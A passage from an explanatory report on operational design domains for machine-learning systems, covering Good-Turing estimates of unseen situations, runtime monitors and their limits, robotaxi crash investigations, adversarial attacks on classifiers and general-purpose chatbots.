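This works because exactly N₁ of the n situations have no other of the same kind in the log. Each of these would have been a new kind to someone who had seen only the others, so the next situation should be a new kind about N₁/n of the time.

In an invented example, a log of 10,000 situations contains 150 kinds that were seen only once. The estimated probability that a future situation will be of a kind missing from the log is 150/10,000, or 1.5% (about one in 67), and calculating it doesn't require knowing how many kinds exist. If the developer tests the system on every kind in the log and no others, 1.5% is also an estimate of the excluded probability.

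Software testers use the same formula. *STADS* (2018) treats a program's behaviours as species and a tester as an ecologist who discovers them. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) points out that if no test has yet exposed an error, the formula also gives an estimated upper limit on the chance that the next test will, because an error would be a new species. That limit wouldn't carry over directly to a log of traffic situations, since a car can fail in a kind of situation it has handled before.

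Koopman (2018), an engineer who works on automated vehicle safety, gives an example that shows what the formula adds to an ordinary failure rate. Two cars each meet an unsafe surprise once every million miles. The first has 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once in 100 million miles. The second has 100,000 kinds, each occurring once in 100 billion miles. After a billion miles of testing, each car has had about 1,000 surprises. The first car's developers have seen every kind about ten times and, with luck, can fix them all. The second car's developers have seen only 1% of the kinds, and fixing those would raise the distance between surprises to just 1.01 million miles.

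The two cars have the same failure rate, but the first car's log should contain almost no kinds of surprise seen only once, while the second car's should contain about 990. The Good-Turing estimate therefore implies that nearly all of the second car's future surprises will be of new kinds.

Developers can also estimate how much data they need in order to see every kind of situation above a certain frequency. *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (2025) uses the coupon collector's problem, which concerns how many random coupons someone must collect to get a full set. A kind that makes up one situation in 1,000 has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in about 3,000 situations, but seeing all the other kinds as well can take more. Koopman's second car could pass such a check and still be unsafe, because each of its surprises is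 extremely rare even though their combined frequency is high.

### Kinds seen too seldom

One recording of a situation is rarely enough to train or test a system on it. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, therefore measure the probability of all the kinds seen fewer than τ times:

Bₙ(τ) = Σₓ P(x) · [Nₙ(x) < τ]

P(x) is the probability of kind x, and Nₙ(x) is how often it appears in n observations. The square bracket equals 1 if the condition inside is true and 0 otherwise. When τ = 1, the formula gives the probability of encountering a kind not seen in those n observations.

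The Good-Turing method can estimate it for higher thresholds too. *Cardinality Estimation Meets Good-Turing* (2015) gives the general formula, in which the kinds seen exactly i times have a combined probability of about (i + 1)Nᵢ₊₁/n. Adding these up gives

Bₙ(τ) ≈ (N₁ + 2N₂ + … + τN_τ)/n

Suppose the invented log also has 60 kinds seen twice, 40 seen three times, 30 seen four times and 20 seen five times. At τ = 5, the blind-spot mass is (150 + 120 + 120 + 120 + 100)/10,000, or 6.1%.

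Pal and colleagues tested this on data from body-worn motion sensors and on hospital records, not on driving. An industry partner's sensor data had 1,674 five-second windows covering 12 activities, and the public benchmark PAMAP2 had 1,533 windows covering 14 activities. The hospital data had 275 admissions, which they grouped by the first four characters of the main diagnosis code. At a threshold of five, the blind-spot mass was 94.9% for both the industry partner's data and the hospital data.

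These figures are less alarming than they look. In the hospital data, 94.9% is 261 of the 275 admissions, and the other 14 can make up at most two diagnoses with five or more patients each. Small samples sorted by detailed diagnosis often look like this. The sensor data had about 140 windows per activity on average, and the figure reached 94.9% only after Pal and colleagues split the activities finely by sensor tilt and movement intensity. A researcher could produce almost any figure by choosing finer or coarser kinds, yet Pal and colleagues take the match between the two datasets as evidence that poor coverage is a general property of machine learning, and they expect similar curves elsewhere.

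The reported results also don't use the Good-Turing method, despite the paper's title. Pal and colleagues treated each kind's share of the records as its true probability, which gives unseen kinds a probability of zero. The blind-spot mass at τ = 1 would therefore be zero for any dataset, however small.

The measure is more useful for deciding what to record next. Pal and colleagues break the total down by kind, so a developer can see which kinds contribute most. They also offer a version that weights each kind by the harm a mistake would do. In their example, a fall has a weight of 1 and walking 0.2.

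### The choice of kinds and a changing environment

The estimates depend on how experts divided the environment into kinds. The estimated chance of meeting a new kind is 100% if every logged situation counts as its own kind, because N₁ then equals n, and zero if all traffic counts as one kind. On PAMAP2, Pal and colleagues first used the 14 activities as kinds, then added the sensor's tilt to make 44 kinds, then the intensity of movement to make 78. The blind-spot mass rose each time. A sensible division separates situations that the system might handle differently. Testers make the same judgement when they divide an ODD into cells.

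Whoever keeps the log must also be able to record new kinds of events. Software that searches recordings for a fixed list of categories, as de Gelder and Op den Camp's did, will never find a category that isn't on the list, so it would make N₁ look reassuringly small. People need to look at the events the software could not classify.

The formula assumes independent observations. The windows in PAMAP2 overlap by half, so a rare movement lasting a few seconds can appear in two of them and no longer count as seen once. For the same reason, a developer should log a strange road event once, not once per video frame.

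The estimate also requires future situations to come from the same environment as the log. A year of driving in Phoenix can't be used to estimate the chance of snow in Boston. Even in one city, the environment changes after release as new vehicles appear and authorities alter road signs. Developers can check for such changes by making the estimate from the first half of the log and then measuring the share of situations in the second half that are of new kinds. If the estimate was 1.5% and the actual share is 4%, the environment has probably changed.

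Developers can keep counting new kinds of input and failures once the system is on sale, alongside the in-service reporting that the new UN rules require. A rise in new kinds of input per thousand hours suggests that the validated set is going out of date. A rise in failures is harder to interpret, because a software update could also have made the system worse.

### Three kinds of monitor

These estimates describe a whole fleet over months, while a runtime monitor has to judge the input that has just arrived. It can't simply check the network's answer against the truth, because the truth isn't available during use, as *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023) notes. Dario and colleagues sort monitors by what they look for instead:

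- An ODD monitor checks stated conditions, such as rain, speed or location, often with sensors other than the camera.
- A data monitor looks for inputs unlike the training data, which researchers call out-of-distribution.
- An error monitor looks for signs that the network's answer is wrong, using its outputs or internal values.

Autoencoder validity checks work as data monitors. The polyhedron around the neuron values of Audi's network reads internal values, as error monitors do.

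Dario and colleagues tried one monitor of each type on the runway detector they had trained on LARD. The ODD monitor compared the aircraft's position and angles with the permitted ranges, but had no weather data. The data monitor measured four properties of each image (brightness, saturation, amount of detail and amount of edges) and rejected the image if any of them was extreme compared with the training images. The error monitor recorded the values in the network's last layer for correct detections, drew boxes around those values, and raised an alarm when a new detection's values fell outside the boxes.

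The table gives the results per 1,000 test images, 202 of which the detector got wrong. The last column is calculated from the published figures.

| Monitors | Wrong images rejected | Correct images rejected | Error rate on accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 20.2% |
| ODD | 46 | 159 | 19.6% |
| Data | 41 | 150 | 19.9% |
| Error | 40 | 66 | 18.1% |
| ODD and error | 74 | 203 | 17.6% |
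| All three | 97 | 311 | 17.7% |

Dario and colleagues emphasise that the three monitors together reject about half of the errors. The monitors also reject 39% of the correct images, so the error rate on the remaining images barely falls. Rejecting the same number of images at random would have removed 82 errors, only 15 fewer than the monitors. Only the error monitor does clearly better than chance by itself. Dario and colleagues conclude that the loss of availability is still too high for a safety-critical system.

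An earlier error monitor had done better on an easier task. The monitor in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (2018) raised an alarm on 4.58% of the images given to a traffic-sign classifier, and the classifier was wrong on 54.54% of those.

ODD monitors can also work much better than this. In *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*, Torens, Jünger and colleagues (2025) tested one at the German Aerospace Center on a drone standing in for an air taxi. They used a network to detect people on the landing site, represented by mannequins. The ODD allowed altitudes of 20 to 50 m, speeds of up to 10 m/s and camera angles within 10 degrees of vertical. The drone made 12 flights, some deliberately outside these limits, and the researchers labelled 587 of the images by hand.

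Across all the labelled images, 74% of the network's detections were correct and it found 51% of the mannequins. Inside the ODD, the figures were 96% and 87%. These results probably differ from the runway detector's because the drone went much further outside its limits, with some flights at 80 m or with the camera tilted by 45 degrees. But even inside the ODD, the network missed 13% of the mannequins, so a pilot could not rely on it to keep people safe.

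On the last flight, Torens and colleagues put three layers of transparent tape over the lens. The amount of edges was at most 0.01 in the blurred images and at least 0.1 in the ordinary ones, so it separated the two sets perfectly. Brightness, saturation and detail hardly changed, so a monitor that measured only those three would not have detected the tape.

#### The cost of a false alarm

Every monitor needs a cutoff, and a stricter one catches more inputs outside the validated domain but makes the system unavailable more often. With the heaviest artificial fog, the data monitor rejected 94% of the runway images that the detector got right. Dario and colleagues consider this acceptable because such images are rare, but how rare they are depends on the airport.

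A false alarm prevents an air taxi from landing automatically. Torens and colleagues point out that this is harmless only while there is an alternative, such as another landing site, a remote pilot or enough battery to hover and look again. If many aircraft raise false alarms at once, the effect is like an attack that shuts the service down. They suggest several warning levels before the ODD's limit, to give a pilot time to prepare. In their design, a light comes on when the monitor rejects an image, and a counter shows how many it has rejected in the last 30 seconds. The pilot can always see the camera picture.

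### Switching components on and off

A flight can continue after one component leaves its ODD if another component can take over. In *Context-Aware Input Selection Using Operational Design Domain*, Torens, Schirmer and Durak of the German Aerospace Center give each sensor and network its own ODD and let software choose between them.

In one example, an aircraft has a laser altimeter that works from 0 to 30 m and a satellite-based one that works from 15 to 1,000 m. At each step, the aircraft's altitude can stay the same or change by 5 m. The software lists every altitude that could come next and activates the smallest set of altimeters that covers them all. At 10 m, the next altitude could be 5, 10 or 15 m, so it uses the laser. At 30 m, the next could be 25, 30 or 35 m. The laser would fail at 35 m, so the software turns on the satellite altimeter before the aircraft gets there.

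The same method can choose between networks that detect people from different heights, which is useful because a small drone may not have the power to run them all. It also makes certification easier, because a developer can add a network for heights of 40 to 60 m without retraining or recertifying the existing ones. The developer can also calculate most of the choices in advance and store them in a table.

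The method guarantees that the system always gets an input from a component inside its ODD, if such a component exists, but sometimes none does. In the example, the landing network covers altitudes up to 20 m at speeds up to 5 m/s, and the next network starts at 20 m, so a drone at 15 m and 10 m/s is outside both. Designers can forbid the aircraft from entering such a state or add a component that covers it. Torens and colleagues also assume that components switch on instantly, and they have not yet tested the method in flight. If an ODD is wrong, the software will select a component that doesn't work.

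### Outside the ODD

When no component can take over, the system needs a fallback. *Automated vehicles* (2026), a survey of European, Swiss and German rules, explains that an automated driving system must recognise the limits of its ODD by itself. According to *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026), ISO 34503 requires the system either to hand over to a person who is ready to drive or to begin a *minimal risk manoeuvre*. This manoeuvre ends in a minimal risk condition, which SAE J3016 defines as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash.

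A car that stops in a motorway lane in fog may meet the definition of a "minimal risk condition" and still be in great danger, so the teleoperation paper keeps that term separate from "safe state". Sometimes it is better to keep driving in a limited way, for example slowly to the next exit. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) distinguishes faults after which a car must be able to keep driving from those after which it only has to stop, because they require different equipment.

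Either response takes time. A car that brakes gently from 30 m/s, at 2 m/s², needs 15 seconds and 225 m to stop, so a monitor that raises the alarm at the edge of a fog bank is too late. In 2022, *Runtime Monitors for Operational Design Domains of Black-Box ML-Models* presented monitors that learn to predict, from a series of observations, whether a system is about to leave its ODD.

A fallback that works for one car can fail when a whole fleet needs it. In December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's robotaxis treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a person to confirm. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. The requests piled up, and some cars waited so long for an answer that they added to the congestion. Waymo eventually told the fleet to pull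 over and suspended the service. Fortune's *What happened when Waymo robotaxis met a San Francisco blackout* (2025) relays reports of cars blocking intersections. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society notes that some robotaxis blocked other robotaxis.

Demand for remote assistance can rise quickly. In a hypothetical fleet of 1,000 cars, if each car needs one minute of help every ten hours, fewer than two assistants are busy on average. If a power cut makes every car need that help every ten minutes, the company needs 100 assistants. Koopman argues in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* that remote assistance is essential for handling rare events and that the industry has to take its effectiveness more seriously.

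The power cut also shows how much the Good-Turing estimate depends on the choice of kinds. A log that had "dark traffic signal" as a kind would have contained plenty of examples, so the estimate would have raised no concern. But Waymo had not prepared for thousands of them on the same day. It has since begun giving its cars information about regional power cuts so that they can make more decisions without human help.

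### When the monitor fails too

The main difficulty with monitors is that they may fail on the same unfamiliar inputs they are supposed to catch. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that this is unavoidable for monitors that rely on the classifier's own confidence or internal values. A network trained to tell cats from dogs learns what separates the two, but it need not learn what separates either from an aeroplane, so it may classify an aeroplane as a dog with high confidence.

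Researchers trained a network on pictures of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested whether a monitor could use the network's internal values to detect pictures of dogs. The monitor scored 0.537, where 0.5 is chance. The researchers also tested confidence-based monitors on 14 ImageNet classifiers. With the cutoff set to accept 95% of familiar images, these monitors missed over 60% of unfamiliar images on average.

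A monitor with those figures would be hard to use on the road. If 100 of every 100,000 inputs were unfamiliar, it would catch fewer than 40 of them and wrongly reject about 5,000 ordinary inputs, so more than 99% of its alarms would be false.

The usual ways of improving a network's ability to recognise unfamiliar inputs have limits. Li and colleagues found that larger models trained on more data do better, but even the largest could not separate some unfamiliar images from familiar ones. Another method combines several networks and measures their disagreement, but this disagreement shrinks as the networks get more training data, even though unfamiliar inputs still exist. Adding an "anything else" category works only if the developer correctly anticipates what kinds of unfamiliar inputs will appear. A network given cups and skyscrapers as its "anything else" examples recognised bottles and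 cans as unfamiliar, but not hamsters and mice.

Theory partly supports this pessimism. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) explains that perfect detection is impossible in general if familiar and unfamiliar data overlap, because the same input could come from either. It also proves that detection is learnable if a fixed distance separates them, but nobody can guarantee that future unfamiliar inputs will be that far from the familiar data.

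Dario and colleagues saw the same weakness in their error monitor, which caught 20% of the errors on ordinary test images but only 6% on images with the strongest noise. They address this by running the ODD and data monitors first, so that the error monitor receives only familiar images. This works for obvious damage, as the data monitor rejected every image with the strongest noise. But under moderate frosted blur, which makes images look as if they were taken through frosted glass, the data and error monitors together caught only 29% of the errors.

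Developers can also use information that doesn't pass through the network, such as a satellite position or a rain sensor reading, which a strange image can't affect. They can compare the camera with a second kind of sensor, or check that a pedestrian doesn't vanish between one frame and the next. However, according to *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024), a monitor that looks only at the input can't easily anticipate where a particular network will fail. Such a monitor works well if the ODD is clear and the network is reliable throughout it, which isn't true of the runway detector, since it often fails inside its ODD.

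Some researchers use a much more broadly trained model as the monitor. In *Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies*, Adejumo, Ankalkope and colleagues (2026) give a vision-language model, which can interpret both pictures and text, the start of a driving video, ask it what the car should do, and compare its answer with what the car did. On 235 generated clips, the monitor was right 83.0% of the time. Their percentages imply that it caught 85 of 110 wrong actions and raised 15 false alarms on 125 normal clips. This approach addresses the objection from Li and colleagues, because a model trained on cats, dogs and aeroplanes is less likely to confuse them. But a false alarm on about one in eight normal clips is far too many for everyday driving.

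Such models are also slow. Runwal, Gajare and colleagues (2026), in *A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles*, had to compress one to reduce each check to about half a second, during which a car at 30 m/s travels 15 m. Under another compression method, the model caught only 10.6% of the anomalies, so a developer who changes the compression has to test the monitor again.

Li and colleagues suggest that for mild changes, such as a noisier camera, it is often better to make the network robust to the change than to detect it. The two aims can conflict. When they trained a network to make low-confidence predictions on unfamiliar images, it became better at flagging most new classes of object, but its accuracy on familiar objects in altered images fell by more than 10%.

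Whichever monitor a developer chooses, people can measure what it misses by reviewing a random sample of the inputs it accepted. If they review 3,000 and find none outside the validated set, they can be 95% confident that at most about one in 1,000 accepted inputs is outside it. They have to repeat the review as the environment changes, and they will miss any inputs that a person can't recognise as outside the set.

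## Accidents and attacks that come from excluded inputs

Developers also learn what they left out when a car encounters it on the road. The designers may never have listed the situation, may have listed it but judged it too rare to matter, or may have listed it and built a system that handled it badly. The difference matters because a longer list of situations doesn't help a car that mishandles the ones already on it. Three American cases give some evidence of which explanation applies, although none settles the question completely.

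### A pedestrian away from a crosswalk

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car, a Volvo SUV with an experimental driving system, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, investigated.

The crash happened inside the system's operational design domain (ODD). According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber allowed testing on mapped urban and rural roads at up to 45 mph, in any lighting, and in most weather except heavy rain and snow. The car was doing about 44 mph on a dry road with street lighting, so a monitor that checked those conditions would not have raised an alarm.

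The NTSB's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), explains how the software predicted the paths of objects. It classified each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other", then combined the usual goal of that class with the object's past positions. For example, it assigned a vehicle in a lane the goal of continuing along the lane, but it assigned no goal to a pedestrian away from a crosswalk. The software could still work out from past positions that such a pedestrian was crossing, but it discarded those positions whenever it changed the person's classification.

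In Tempe, the classification kept changing and was never "pedestrian":

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Stationary or along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
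| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

The system recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, when the car was about 22 m away at 43 mph. Uber had limited automatic braking to 7 m/s², so the car needed about 27 m to stop. Uber had also programmed the system to delay braking for one second in an emergency, in case of a false alarm. If the system could not avoid the crash after that second, it would sound an alert and slow down gradually. The car hit the woman at 39 mph. On that road, the Volvo could brake at about 9 m/s² and stop in roughly 21 m, plus the distance it travelled before the brakes took hold, so full braking would at least have made the impact much slower.

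The software's design didn't account for jaywalkers, but Uber knew about them. The company trained its operators to expect jaywalkers, and some operators told investigators that they occasionally met them. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. The NTSB criticises Uber for not managing a risk that it should have anticipated, but doesn't report that anyone at Uber had estimated how often people jaywalk and judged it too rare to design for.

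Listing the situation would probably not have been enough, because the software never classified the woman as a pedestrian. A goal for pedestrians away from crosswalks would not have applied to her. Uber later ran the recorded sensor data through newer software, which classified her correctly 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and began braking more than 4 seconds before it. That version included jaywalking as a possible goal, but it also kept an object's past positions when its classification changed and no longer held back the brakes, so we can't tell from the simulation how much the jaywalking goal contributed.

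Uber relied on the operator to handle whatever the software could not. She was streaming a video on her phone and spent nearly a third of the trip looking down towards it. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash, and Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision of operators as contributing factors. An attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the woman or at least slow down. Uber had also disabled Volvo's emergency braking because the two sets of radars might interfere with each other.

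### A pedestrian thrown into the car's path

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her in front of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked, hit her at 18.6 mph and stopped. It then moved again to pull over, dragging the woman underneath it for about 20 feet.

Cruise (2024) released two reports it had commissioned, one from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and one from the engineering consultancy Exponent. Neither is an official investigation. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, draws on both but recommends assuming that they show the company in the best possible light.

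The impact and the dragging had different causes. Before the impact, the robotaxi was tracking both the woman and the other car, and it predicted paths for them that were consistent with a collision. But according to Exponent, the software did not consider that they might collide, or that she might end up in the robotaxi's lane. It seems that nobody had listed this situation. Afterwards, Cruise employees called the idea of tracking a pedestrian through such a crash "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical", but their remarks do not show that anyone had considered the situation beforehand and judged it too rare.

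Exponent concluded that the robotaxi might have been unable to avoid hitting her even if it had reacted to the first collision. Koopman disagrees, citing one of Exponent's own figures. The woman entered the robotaxi's lane 0.78 seconds before impact, about 21.5 feet (6.6 m) ahead, when the robotaxi was doing 18.4 mph (8.2 m/s). Braking at 8 m/s² would have stopped it in about 4.2 m, which leaves 0.28 seconds for the software and brakes to respond. A computer might respond in time, but Exponent's report gives 1.5 seconds as a typical limit for human drivers in a simple emergency. The impact was therefore probably unpreventable by the standard UN Regulation 157 uses, which is an attentive human driver.

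Koopman also criticises the robotaxi for speeding up earlier, from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph, while the woman was crossing its lane. It sped up because it predicted that she would be out of the way in time. California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk.

The dragging is a clearer case of the system mishandling a listed situation. Cruise had written rules for what its cars should do after a collision, including one with a pedestrian. After a frontal impact of this kind, the car was supposed to stay where it was, but after a side impact it could pull over. Just before this impact, the sensors used to locate the collision could detect only the woman's raised leg, and the software wrongly recorded a side impact. The robotaxi was already in the outermost lane, where it was allowed to stop, but the map had the edge of that lane in the wrong place, which made matters worse.

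The car moved off about a twentieth of a second after stopping, too soon for a remote assistant to step in. Pulling over was meant as a minimal risk manoeuvre, but it added to the woman's injuries. Koopman recommends that a car wait briefly for remote assistance after any collision, even if it blocks traffic.

Cruise's first two written reports to the federal safety regulator didn't mention that its car had dragged a pedestrian. The new UN rules also rely on manufacturers to report serious events, and a similar omission could hide a situation that other developers need to add to their lists of situations to test.

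### Closed freeway lanes

Three Waymo robotaxis drove into an active construction closure on Highway 101 south of San Francisco on 5 November 2026 (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). Six days later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's cars from the state's freeways. The department also cited an incident on Highway 280, where a Waymo reportedly tried to pass police cars that were holding back traffic. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) quotes the department's complaint of "recurring incursions" into construction zones despite earlier corrections. Waymo said that nobody was hurt on Highway 101 and that its cars hit nothing.

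Waymo knew for months before its recall that its robotaxis could drive into closed freeway work zones. In April, its cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs and into construction zones. In May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane. Neowin's *Waymo recalls self driving software after cars enter closed freeway work zones* reports that the company restricted freeway driving after these incidents and decided on a recall in June. The recall covered more than 3,800 robotaxis and followed at least 13 such incidents, according to ABC7 News' *10 freeway closure*.

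By November, closed lanes were on Waymo's list, so the company is unlikely to have thought them too rare to matter, but its cars still handled them badly. It is unclear whether the cars failed to recognise the closure on Highway 101 or recognised it and chose the wrong path. It is also unclear how thoroughly Waymo had tested its corrections. The incident with the police cars is harder to classify because nothing public shows whether Waymo had prepared for it.

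California responded by narrowing the domain to exclude freeways. A map is enough to keep a car off freeways, whereas a ban on closed lanes alone would have required the cars to recognise them. Waymo also suspended freeway driving in its other markets. It had offered freeway trips in only five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*), so most areas were unaffected.

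### How negligible risks add up

Some situations really are rare. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) estimated that the fault behind the dragging could contribute to a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. At the lower frequency, someone who drives 13,000 miles a year would have such a collision about once in 7,700 years. A designer with a long list of more common problems might reasonably leave the fault for later.

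But a car can meet many different rare situations, and their rates add up:

total rate = r₁ + r₂ + … + r_K

Here each r is the rate per mile of one kind of situation, and K is the number of kinds. Suppose designers leave out 1,000 kinds, each of which occurs once in 100 million miles. The total rate is 1,000/100,000,000 per mile, or once in 100,000 miles. A fleet of 1,000 cars that each drive 100 miles a day would encounter one of these situations per day on average.

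Most of those encounters would end harmlessly, but if one in 1,000 killed someone, the excluded situations alone would cause one death per 100 million miles. The rate for all driving in the United States is a little over one. The car could therefore be about as deadly as the average driver even if the designers were right that each situation was individually negligible.

The expected rates add up even if the situations are related, as long as no event counts twice. If several situations tend to occur together, as during a storm, the fleet will have more days with few or no events and some days with very many.

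Limiting how often each excluded situation occurs does not limit how often excluded situations occur in total. If designers exclude 1,000 kinds of situation and want no more than one excluded situation per 10 million miles, each kind can occur only once in 10 billion miles on average. No test programme could measure a rate that low directly. It is more practical to estimate the combined rate of all situations missing from a log, as the Good-Turing method does.

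An event seems rarer when it is described in more detail. An accident in which a pedestrian crosses against the signal, stops for oncoming traffic, gets hit by a car in the next lane and lands in front of a robotaxi sounds far-fetched, as any accident does if the description is detailed enough. "Something suddenly appears in the lane at close range" covers the same event and happens all the time. Designers can also write a response to the broader description. Cruise's software had lost reliable track of the woman by the time it braked, and it braked because something was occupying the road ahead. That response came late, but it didn't depend on anyone having listed the accident.

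### Waymo's overall record

A system can exclude many situations and still have a good average safety record. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Waymo had analysed more than 270 million driverless miles, driven through June 2026, and found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had.

The comparison comes from Waymo, which has an interest in the result, and it depends on how well the company matched the human drivers to its own cars' driving. But unlike the test results in earlier sections, it counts crashes on public roads whether or not anyone foresaw the situation, so it includes those caused by excluded inputs. If situations Waymo had overlooked were causing many injuries, the reduction could not be this large.

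The figure is much weaker evidence about deaths. At the national rate, human drivers would cause about three deaths in 270 million miles. Even zero deaths over that distance would show, with 95% confidence, only that the true rate was below about 1.1 per 100 million miles, roughly the rate for human drivers.

It also can't show how the cars behave in a particular rare situation. If a car enters a closed lane without crashing, the count of injury crashes doesn't change, even though the car could easily have killed a road worker. California's ban is therefore compatible with Waymo's good record. The department acted on a specific danger that had already recurred, and it still allowed the cars to drive on city streets.

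### Attackers choose the input

Estimates of how often an input occurs don't apply to attackers, who choose inputs for their effect. A failure that occurs once in 100 million miles of ordinary driving adds almost nothing to the crash rate, but someone who can recreate its cause at a busy junction can make it happen to one car after another. The risk of an attack depends on whether anyone can produce the input, how much money and effort that would take, and what they would gain.

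Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, argue that most research on defences had ignored these questions. Researchers usually gave their imaginary attacker a randomly chosen image that the classifier got right, and allowed only a tiny change to it. Gilmer and colleagues looked for real situations that matched this and other possible restrictions:

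| What the attacker may use | Example |
|---|---|
| A change nobody can detect | No convincing example found |
| Any change that preserves particular content | An illegal stream of a boxing match, which must stay watchable |
| Anything that doesn't look suspicious | A disguise that has to get past security guards as well as a camera |
| Anything that carries a certain kind of content | A spam email, which must still deliver its advertisement |
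| Anything at all | A thief's attempts to unlock a stolen phone by its face recognition |

The best-known example from Gilmer and colleagues is an attacker who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign. They point out that the attacker could simply knock the sign over, which requires no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light. Many papers had instead imagined an attacker who alters the sign so slightly that people notice nothing but the car misreads it. This takes expertise, and it may not work on the car's actual software or from every angle.

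Cars must cope with knocked-over signs anyway, because wind blows signs down and some junctions lack a sign they should have. The defence against crude attacks like this one is largely the same as for accidents. A car is safer in both cases if its map marks where to stop, or if it slows down at any junction where it can't see crossing traffic.

This criticism also applies to many verification proofs, because a proof that covers only tiny changes to a photograph rules out a kind of attack that few attackers would need. Gilmer and colleagues accept that there can be good reasons to study tiny changes, but they don't find security a convincing one. They add that the usual score is an average over randomly chosen images, whereas an attacker may be able to choose the starting image.

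If attackers commit to a method first, defenders can collect examples of it and train a detector, but if the detector comes first, attackers who know how it works can design inputs that it accepts. Many published defences had been tested only against attackers who did not adapt in this way or did not search hard enough. Gilmer and colleagues cite three papers that together found 18 proposed defences to be weaker than their inventors had reported. Similarly, the share of unfamiliar inputs that a runtime monitor catches in ordinary traffic does not indicate how well it will work against someone who has studied it.

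### Rules that also limit the attacker

Attackers can't always produce whatever input they like. In *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints*, Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues (2021) studied records of network traffic and features of phishing websites, two kinds of data in which some combinations of values are impossible. Internet traffic, for example, uses several protocols, including TCP and UDP, and only TCP has certain markers called flags. A record of UDP traffic with a TCP flag can't be genuine, so a security system can discard it without running the classifier.

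Sheatsley and colleagues learned such rules from data with a method by the computer scientist Leslie Valiant. It starts with every possible rule and deletes each one that a genuine record breaks. Take just two facts about a record, whether it is TCP and whether it has a flag. There are four possible rules, each of which forbids one combination:

| Forbidden combination | Genuine record that breaks the rule | Result |
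|---|---|---|
| TCP with a flag | TCP with a flag | Deleted |
| TCP without a flag | TCP without a flag | Deleted |
| UDP without a flag | UDP without a flag | Deleted |
| UDP with a flag | None | Kept |

The remaining rule is the correct one, and no expert had to write it down.

The researchers then attacked classifiers, assuming an attacker with full knowledge of the model, and up to 82% of the attack inputs broke at least one rule. They also let the attacker adapt by altering the offending inputs until they obeyed the rules or had changed too much to be useful. Enforcing the rules still raised the classifiers' accuracy by up to 34%. The rules were the loosest that the method could learn, which favours the attacker, so this is good evidence that domain knowledge can make some systems harder to attack.

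Both figures are the highest that Sheatsley and colleagues report, so the benefit was smaller in other experiments. Learned rules also have the same weakness as an operational design domain derived from recordings. If every TCP record in the data had happened to have a flag, the method would have kept the rule that TCP records must have one, and the system would have discarded genuine traffic without flags.

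For cameras, the benefit is much less certain. Sheatsley and colleagues contrast their data with images, which have no comparable rules because any combination of pixel values makes a legitimate image file. An attacker who can't get into a car's computer has to change something the camera can see, and the change must work at different distances, from different angles and in different light. These limits make subtle attacks on cars difficult, but they don't prevent simple ones such as knocking over a sign.

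## General-purpose models, whose conditions of use are hard to state

A car's camera records only what is in front of the car, so a designer who knows the roads knows a lot about the images. A general-purpose model, such as the one behind a chatbot, accepts any text or image, and people use it for things its developer never planned. In *Developing trustworthy AI applications with foundation models*, Mock, Schmidt and colleagues (2024) call it "practically impossible" to describe such a model's inputs the way an operational design domain (ODD) describes a car's.

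Designers can exclude most possible images as noise, but they can't dismiss an odd text request as noise, because a real person typed it and wants an answer. Mock and colleagues give a cake recipe as an example of a nonsensical input to a chatbot that fixes internet connections, though a customer could easily paste one in. For text, designers mostly exclude requests that could occur but that the system isn't meant to handle.

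A car's operator can make excluded inputs less likely by keeping the car off certain roads, but a chatbot's operator can't stop people from asking about excluded topics such as cakes, and has to reduce the failure rate on those requests instead. Unlike a car when a pedestrian steps out, a chatbot can decline to handle the input, and testers can check whether it declines when it should.

Users also adapt to the system. GOV.UK Chat answers the British public's questions from official guidance. *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (Government Digital Service, 2026) reports that users said it felt more capable than they had expected from a government chatbot. *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (Government Digital Service, 2026) adds that some wanted an adviser who could see their personal records, which the product does not offer. People who are impressed by a chatbot will probably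 ask it for more, so past requests may be a poor guide to future ones.

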